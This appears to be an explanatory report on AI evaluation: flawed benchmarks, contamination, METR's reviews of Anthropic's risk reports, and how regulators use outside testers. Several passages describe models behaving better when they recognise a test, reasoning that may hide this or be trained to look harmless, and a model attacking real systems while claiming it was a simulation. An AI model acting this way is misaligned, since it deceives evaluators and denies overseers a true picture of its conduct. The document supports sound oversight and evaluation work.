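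The audit also makes the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro look odd, because the leading models had reached 80.3% when only about 70% of the tasks were sound. Even if they solved every sound task, they must have passed about a third of the broken ones. Some tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Models may also have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the original solution. The scores therefore include both undeserved passes and undeserved failures, and dividing by 0.7 would not correct them.

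*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes faults in other tests of AI agents and provides a checklist for test makers. TAU-bench, which tests customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. The grader checked that the agent hadn't made a forbidden change to a database, so an agent that did nothing passed. The paper found that faults of this kind could overstate or understate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. An engineer can catch this one quickly with an empty submission, as when checking a training environment. Reading 20 passes and 20 failures chosen at random takes longer, perhaps two days, but also reveals faults that nobody thought to test for.

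### Getting the most out of the model

Even with sound questions and a fair grader, a low score may reflect weak elicitation. Suppose a model fails 30 of 100 tasks. An engineer reads the transcripts and finds that the model ran out of time in eight, a tool crashed in four, and the model made a real mistake in 18. The 12 timeouts and crashes are weak evidence of the model's ability. With more time and a working tool, the score could rise from 70% to as much as 82%. If the company had decided that a score of 80% would delay the release, it should rerun those 12 tasks before it accepts the result.

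A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and can organise many attempts at one task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a higher score after that date does not necessarily mean the model is better. Epoch also uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines. A company that compares Epoch's figure with a developer's figure for all 500 tasks is comparing results from different scaffolds and slightly different tests.

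How much effort is enough depends on who might use the model and what they could spend. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR questioned Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought that a very expensive scaffold, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make the model reliable on hour-long software tasks. It classed this as a minor issue because such a scaffold was impractical and a model would need to be far more capable than that to sabotage a company's work. Someone who knew only that Anthropic had not tried the strongest scaffold could not have judged whether the omission mattered.

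METR also asked Anthropic to confirm in writing that METR's access was enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. It also asked about abilities that appeared only with tools or settings METR didn't know about. Buyers can ask a developer the same questions. Otherwise, an outside tester may spend weeks trying to get good results without a setting that all the developer's employees use.

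### Questions the model has seen

A model whose training data included the test may reproduce a solution that it could not have worked out. The developer may not know about this problem, which is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified comes from public code that developers commonly use for training, and people have discussed its tasks and solutions widely online. If a layperson asks whether the company trained its model on the test, the company may answer "no" in good faith and be wrong.

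OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a new setting called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the setting might have appeared in a later version of the software and predicted that hidden tests would check for it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task test, slightly more than the best published score rose in the six months before the audit (6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%). This doesn't show that contamination caused the rise, but the effect was large enough to matter.

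OpenAI then looked for contamination systematically. It had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach based on what had worked. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its prompts, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

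This kind of questioning can prove that a model has seen a task, but a model that doesn't reproduce the task may still benefit from having seen it. A buyer can test for that benefit by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing scores. If the model gets 80% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, memory is a likely reason. Judging whether the difficulty is the same takes someone who knows the subject. OpenAI's longer-term answer is to have experts write tests privately, which costs more and prevents outsiders from checking the questions as FutureHouse did.

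### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better than usual in a test because it recognises the test, so an evaluation can greatly understate how often the model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, 1,000 runs will produce about one case of misbehaviour (1,000 × 10% × 1%). The evaluator will report a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate customers will experience.

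Reading the model's reasoning for remarks like "this is probably a test" helps less than one might expect. Anthropic argued in 2025 that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but doubted that recognising a test was a complex task. A model might learn during training to tell tests from real use without writing the thought down. METR therefore considered Anthropic's alignment results weaker than the company claimed, although it worried less because Opus 4's abilities were limited. That is less reassuring for today's models. The reasoning can be just as misleading in the opposite case. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that everything was simulated.

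METR suggested testing directly whether a model can tell evaluations from real use, perhaps after training it to do that well. If it can, an evaluation scientist can look for the clues, such as company names that sound invented or a secret file that is too easy to find, and rewrite the scenarios to remove them. Copying scenarios from real sessions also helps. The scientist can then compare the model's behaviour in the old and new versions. A model that behaves worse when a scenario becomes more realistic was probably responding to the clues.

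### From the score to the decision

A sound score may still not answer the buyer's question. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit. The test gave only a lower limit, but the decision depended on how much more the model could do. METR relied on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

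A high score on the hardest available tasks may mean that the test is now too easy, though a layperson might find "we tested it on our hardest tasks" reassuring. An informed reader looks at where the model failed. METR noticed that Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. A research manager can learn more from those observations about whether the model could replace a researcher than from the number of tasks it passed.

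Sometimes the evidence concerns the wrong ability. Anthropic cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as one sign that the model could not carry out complicated plans. METR saw almost no connection between the two, because a model can be easy to fool and still be very capable. The buyer can avoid some of these problems by writing down before the test which results would change its decision. If it would release the model whatever the score, it doesn't need the test for that decision. If even a perfect score would not settle the question, it needs harder tasks.

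### Reviewing evidence instead of repeating the test

An outsider can't always repeat a test, because the evidence may come from private company data or the test may take too long. The outsider can instead review the developer's evidence by reading its argument, asking for what is missing and deciding whether the conclusion follows. METR has done several such reviews for Anthropic, which publishes reports on the risks of its own models.

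The 2025 review concerned sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own might help cause a later catastrophe. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first replied that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Uncovering this required knowing that training can make a model's reasoning misleading, but did not require running the model.

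METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model. During the process, the number of significant issues METR raised fell from six to three and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic fixed some of them. METR agreed that the risk was low, but acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

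The next year's review, of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer rule out much. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none thought the model met the company's threshold.

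METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies flaws in the survey. The most important question asked whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey's title and introduction also made clear that the company wanted to use it to rule the ability in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see."

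Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people who had given the reassuring answer. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressured the five strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of them never directly answered the question again, and METR noted that Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no" in its report. METR also doubted that employees could estimate such things accurately, since its own randomised trials had shown how hard it is for developers to judge AI's effect on their work.

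METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own evaluations and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model automating a key field of research. The inadequate support matters for later models because a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" could give the same reassurance about a model much closer to the threshold. METR recommended adding an answer such as "below 1%," asking more people and wording the questions neutrally.

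### A conclusion without most of its evidence

A public report can hide how close a result is to a threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was equally consistent with 1.97 and 1.3. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

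METR also made its own estimate, published on the same day as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

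The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR judged overall that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Someone who sees only "twice as fast" may treat it as a measurement with a small error, but a reader who understands the analysis can ask which choices lower the estimate and whether they make sense.

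Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

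Outsiders therefore have to judge METR as well as its argument. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, and METR reached no conclusion on that question. These disclosures show readers where to be careful, but they can't replace the missing data.

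### What the reviews took

METR could do this work because Anthropic gave it material that few buyers would receive.

| Subject and year | Access | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, 2025 | Full report and draft internal review, internal test data, written answers, calls with staff, one structured interview | A small team, about ten weeks from first draft to publication |
| Automated research, February 2026 report | Private supplement, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups with staff | A small team, just over seven weeks |
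| Speed of research, November 2026 | Private data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, with about 15 interviews | About 2.5 full-time people for 11 weeks |

The last of these comes to about 27 weeks of one person's work, not counting the time Anthropic's staff spent answering questions. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even then, METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. In a smaller review, for a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

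Reviewing and testing work well together. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. That was too little time to repeat every benchmark properly, but a reviewer can rerun a few benchmarks with surprising scores and look more closely at the rest if the new scores don't match.

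Access has broadened since then. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest in the subject because it is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but METR's criticism of the February survey supports the point about expertise.

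The contract should specify what the reviewer may publish. During the review of the February 2026 report, Anthropic could veto publication, but it did not do so and redacted nothing. For the November assessment, it could remove any information that was not already public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the removed material. A buyer that relies on a review should check that the reviewer had this right to disclose, because without it a report can look complete even when its most important evidence has been removed.

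## How regulators commission outside testers and rely on them

Regulators often have to act on reports they did not commission, such as METR's reviews for Anthropic, where they chose neither the tester nor the questions. Most people who could point out such a report's weaknesses work for the company it describes or for a rival. An AI company can replace a vendor it distrusts, but a regulator still has to decide what to do about the model even if it distrusts the report.

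### Four ways to get a model tested

Officials can test a model themselves, hire a contractor, approve private auditors whom the companies then pay, or read reports that the companies commissioned.

| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Who picks the test | What officials must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | The regulator | The regulator | Build the test, run it and keep it from harming outsiders |
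| Contractor | The regulator | The regulator, often on the contractor's advice | Specify, supervise and accept the work |
| Approved auditor | The company, from a list | The auditor, within the regulator's rules | Judge the auditors and recheck some of their work |
| Company's own report | The company | The company and its tester | Notice what is missing and ask for it |

A newcomer may not notice what a company's report leaves out, even though reading one looks like the easiest task. For example, the report may describe many careful tests of hacking and virology but none of whether the model evades its monitors.

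Companies that choose their own auditors can also look for a lenient one. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of five evaluators would mistakenly pass it 20% of the time. If the regulator assigns one evaluator at random, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the company can try all five privately and submit the best report, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, provided the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Trying several evaluators works even if all of them are honest. The regulator can prevent this by making companies register every outside test before it starts and hand over every result.

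A regulator can also combine these arrangements within one audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into three steps: developing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. For the security of American radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while public bodies judge only the auditors. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps.

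### Public bodies in late 2026

The main public bodies differ greatly in money and legal power. The European staff figure below comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The American budget and the comparison with Britain come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story.

| Body | Staff or budget | Power over a model |
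|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 people in the unit that evaluates models | Can demand documents and access, run evaluations and restrict sales, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | About eight times the American budget, so roughly $80 million a year | None in law; it tests by agreement |
| US center for AI testing | $10 million a year | None in law; companies take part voluntarily |

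The EU's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. They cover evaluations before a model's release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents don't settle whether it complies, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, including members of a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. Panel members must be independent of AI developers and can alert the Office to a dangerous model. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for technical-assistance contracts worth about €9 million in total. The contractors were to help with risk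 modeling and build tests for areas such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

These arrangements bring in knowledge that 36 people could not have. But a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover will have its own experts dispute the contractor's findings, and someone at the Office has to decide who is right. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the staff to 160 by 2030. In *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article on the request, AI Founders expects the present team to respond mainly to complaints and not to inspect systematically. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

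The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act, sets out the detailed terms for outside testers. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own testing. They may skip the outside test if the model is similar enough to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

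The company makes both judgements first. To challenge a claim that nobody was qualified, an official has to know who works in the field and whether a competent group would have accepted the time and access the company offered.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and experience but no such powers. If a lab refuses to share a model, or shares it only two days before release, the Institute can object but cannot order the lab to delay the release.

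The American center lacks Britain's budget and Europe's powers. The government recently renamed it from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News reports that the center hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The center has also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August.

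Officials at the center now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether either has while the center publishes nothing. A bill to write the center into law and authorise its funding passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

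With so little money, the center relies on partners. In October, through a partnership with the center, Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Because Meta owns a large stake in Scale, an agency should have one of its chemists read the questions before it uses the test to compare Meta's models with a competitor's. Someone should also ask whether Scale has sold similar questions as training data.

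A separate American process covers models' cyber abilities. A June 2026 executive order asks national security agencies to build a classified test of these abilities. Participating developers then give the government access to any model that meets the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

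### California's auditors

American states have gone further than Congress in regulating outside testers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws. The first, SB 813, creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The second, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from doing "covered" audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

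Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The registry would therefore probably include someone who checks whether a lab follows its published safety plan. It might not include someone who measures how well the model can design a virus, unless a state law requires that measurement. Because a registry only records who may do audits, the state will also need staff who can read an audit and repeat parts of it to find out who does them well.

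The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards are still developing and California's own could conflict with them. OpenAI supported the bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The timing gives both positions some weight. Rules written now may not suit the models that auditors registering in 2029 will work on, which will be several generations newer than today's. Until then, however, anyone in California can claim to be an AI auditor. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, but Johnson (2026) finds in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

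### What the companies propose

Some of the most detailed proposals come from companies that would have to follow them. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers of the most capable models to test them for catastrophic risks and engage external evaluators. Within six months of the rules taking effect, each company would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient ones.

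Officials would have to decide whether free use of a company's models, which Anthropic has given METR, counts as a financial tie. They could reasonably allow it, but an official who has never run an evaluation may not know whether free use saves the tester a little money or most of the cost of testing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access similar to its employees'. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a model's release, or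 its training or use inside the company. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.

Embedded evaluators can see decisions that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as a manager's choice to keep using a flawed training environment. METR's team works at Anthropic with Anthropic's consent. If the law required companies to host evaluators, a company could not end the arrangement over a report it disliked. The evaluators would still need a government contact who understood the problem and had the authority to act.

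Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's earlier essay by arguing that the leader of the company winning the race should not design the rules for it. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, but a company can sincerely want regulation and still favour a version that suits it. Officials can use a company's draft if they have staff who can tell which clauses serve the public and which mainly serve the company.

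The proposals also depend on institutions that hardly exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's framework, published shortly before Anthropic's, specifies the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on. Policymakers would have to build most of those. Licensing also cannot remove the difficulty, noted in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), of building evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know.

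### The FAA and the 737 MAX

In his June essay, Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

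In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. Cohen and Levinthal warned about this failure, in which information reaches an organization but not the people in it who need it.

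Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf did not pass on some of the missing information. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report, also from 2020, they knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a fault of this kind in a simulator session. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the responding employees in such roles said they had experienced undue pressure.

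Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must now individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The law also limits how much work on critical design features the FAA can delegate before it has reviewed the underlying assumptions, and penalizes interfering with the employees who act for the FAA.

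An AI regulator could miss a change in the same way if a lab gave a model new tools or more computing time per answer after the safety tests. The rules should require companies to report such changes, and the report has to reach someone who knows which earlier test results they undermine. Embedded evaluators from METR are better placed than Boeing's employees were because the lab does not employ them, though they may still hope to work there.

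### Consultants whom the banks paid

During the American housing crisis, banks foreclosed on many homes using faulty paperwork. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ordered more than a dozen mortgage companies to hire independent consultants to review foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and identify borrowers who had lost money through the companies' errors. More than four million borrowers were eligible. The companies chose and paid the consultants, subject to the regulators' approval.

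By January 2013 the consultants had cost about $2 billion and most reviews were unfinished. The regulators replaced nearly all the reviews with negotiated payments, and borrowers were eventually due about $3.9 billion in cash.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the reviews in 2013 and 2014 and found that the consultants used different sampling methods. The regulators had no good way to check whether the consultants treated similar cases alike. Because most of the reviews were incomplete, the regulators also lacked reliable figures on how many borrowers each company had harmed. They instead paid borrowers by broad category, from $300 to $125,000 each. In November 2013 the OCC issued standards for its staff to assess the independence, expertise and resources of such consultants.

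Critics focused most on whether the consultants were independent, but even independent consultants would have produced inconsistent results if each had used its own method. A regulator that relies on several AI evaluators can check for inconsistency at the start, with little effort, by giving them all the same 50 transcripts, asking which show dangerous behaviour, and comparing the answers. Someone on its staff has to read and settle the disagreements, as with disagreements over labels.

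### Britain's skilled persons

British financial regulators can order a firm to pay for a report by a "skilled person," usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. Traditionally, the firm nominates the reviewer and the regulator approves the choice. The firm's contract with the reviewer must allow the reviewer to speak to the regulator directly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) orders dozens of these reports in a typical year.

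Skilled persons had a large role in a scheme to compensate small businesses for complicated interest-rate contracts that banks had sold them. From 2012, nine banks reviewed their own past sales, and skilled persons checked the banks' decisions. In an early sample of 173 sales, more than 90% had broken at least one rule. The banks eventually paid about £2.2 billion.

The FCA's predecessor agreed with the banks to exclude from the scheme customers it classed as sophisticated, who accounted for about a third of the sales. In 2021 John Swift, a barrister whom the FCA had asked to review the scheme, concluded that this was wrong, but the FCA disagreed. The skilled persons were not instructed to review the excluded sales, so however careful they were, the regulator could not learn from their work how many of those customers the banks had misled.

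Customers could not easily challenge the reviewers either. In 2018 the Court of Appeal rejected a business's attempt to have judges review the work of KPMG, the skilled person at Barclays.

Since April 2013 the regulators have also been able to appoint the skilled person themselves and charge the firm. AI regulators could copy this fairly easily. The company would still pay, but the evaluator would answer to the regulator and have less reason to please the company. Officials would then have to write the evaluator's brief, which takes more expertise than approving the company's choice of evaluator.

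### Which tests to keep in public hands

Stein and colleagues studied nine American auditing regimes to see when public bodies do the work themselves. Public bodies were more involved where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. They therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially "white-box" tests, in which the tester can examine the model's inner workings, and "gray-box" tests, which give partial access. Private firms, overseen by the public body, could audit a company's management and security and run "black-box" tests, in which the tester only sends prompts and reads the answers.

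As a rough first approximation, the study estimates that a large jurisdiction like the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff for this, as in nuclear safety. It describes how regulators divide the work but does not measure how well each arrangement works. A public body can be heavily involved at every step and still lack important facts. The study places aviation among the fields with this level of involvement, but the engineers responsible for certifying the 737 MAX did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

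A better reason for public bodies to test models is that they learn from doing it, as companies learn from their own research. Stein and colleagues advise AI safety institutes to build expertise by auditing models themselves. Even a small regulator should therefore run a few tests from start to finish each year.

The policy writer Leicht argues for private evaluators with government backing. Leicht says the American government lacks the talent to oversee the labs itself, and its departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, so expertise built in one department could go unused if another wins. Outside evaluators could serve whichever department won. Leicht also argues that these evaluators already know the labs' staff and practices, and that embedding officials in private companies would be a more intrusive form of state control.

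The argument about stranded expertise is strong, given what has happened to CAISI this year, but few evaluators could do the job. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being a complete embedded evaluator and investigator, with Apollo Research approaching that level, and considers it unreasonable to depend on a single organisation. A fault at one supplier can spread quickly, as it did to the four labs that used Irregular's test environment. Leicht also accepts that the government would need some of its own capacity to oversee the evaluators, though less than it would need to oversee the training of frontier models. That is probably true, but a $10 million center with no permanent director cannot provide even that smaller capacity.

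The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. For instance, a company could answer a lawsuit by pointing to a favourable audit of something unrelated to the harm. Supporters of a private market can reply that a bad public test could have the same effects. A public body can also be harder to replace than an auditor who loses a licence.

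The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise for the classified cyber tests in which federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would act as outside assessors and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. But they might hesitate to tell the agencies that fund them that a standard is wrong.

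### Who assigns the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they selected. This is slightly overstated, since Britain's AI Security Institute chooses its own tests. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators, so they would not need the companies' money.

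A randomized experiment with environmental auditors in India, cited by Stein and colleagues, provides unusually good evidence for this kind of reform. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported illegal readings as legal. Duflo and others (2013) placed some factories under a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories reduced their pollution.

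The researchers introduced these changes together, so the result does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Two engineers measuring a chimney with the same instrument should get nearly the same reading, but two competent teams can get different scores from the same AI model because they used different scaffolds. An AI regulator that copied the system would need people who could tell whether scores differed because of an honest difference in method or because an auditor was lenient.

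### Capture through information

Regulatory capture usually means that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribes or promises of jobs if officials learn most of what they know from the industry. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for a related problem, in which companies gain influence by sending an agency more technical material than it can process.

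Both problems could arise with AI. Suppose a lab sends the EU AI Office 4,000 pages on a new model. Officials have three weeks, so they ask the lab to walk them through the main points. The lab's scientists do this honestly, but they spend most of the time on biological weapons, which they consider the greatest risk, and barely mention manipulation. Six months later, the Office writes guidance that adopts the lab's priorities, with a long chapter on biological weapons and two paragraphs on manipulation.

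Embedded evaluators could develop the same blind spots. Leicht acknowledges that evaluators who get on well with a lab's staff may become less willing to confront them, and suggests rotating evaluators and supporting more organisations. Leicht thinks the problem is worse now because labs can choose whether to admit evaluators. A legal right of access would remove the fear of losing access, but evaluators could still adopt the staff's assumptions after a year of sharing their offices and chat channels.

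Only the labs know how they trained their models and what went wrong along the way, so officials would lose a great deal by keeping them at a distance, as some critics of the industry recommend. Officials can keep listening to the labs while making sure they have other sources. They might ask a rival lab's scientists to criticise a report with the secrets removed, or pay an academic group to argue that the model is more dangerous than the company thinks. They could interview junior staff without their managers. Before the company's briefing, two officials could each write down the five questions they most want answered, and check afterwards how many the briefing covered.

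### Whether public bodies can afford the experts

A common objection to public testing is that governments cannot match the industry's pay, and they do pay less. In 2025 the standard US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, and Britain's AI Security Institute advertised packages of up to about £145,000 for senior researchers. A leading lab may pay the same people several times as much, partly in shares.

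The British figure includes a special allowance on top of normal civil-service pay, so governments can make exceptions to their pay rules. Some researchers will also accept less money for work they consider important. Leicht expects official recognition to help private evaluators recruit people who now think they can have more influence inside a lab. An agency with real power over releases could attract them for the same reason. Pay also does not explain all of the American center's difficulties, since a director lost the job within days and a higher salary would not have prevented that.

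A regulator needs people who can tell whether a test was sound, but they don't have to be capable of training the best model. It can hire people with rarer skills by the week, as the EU does. It can also borrow staff from AI companies, though these staff bring their employers' assumptions and may return to the companies they have just inspected.

Stein and colleagues suggest funding the work with both public money and industry fees. A hundred specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $50 million a year. That is five times the American center's budget but less than Britain spends on its institute, so the pay scale is a bigger obstacle for a large government than the total cost.

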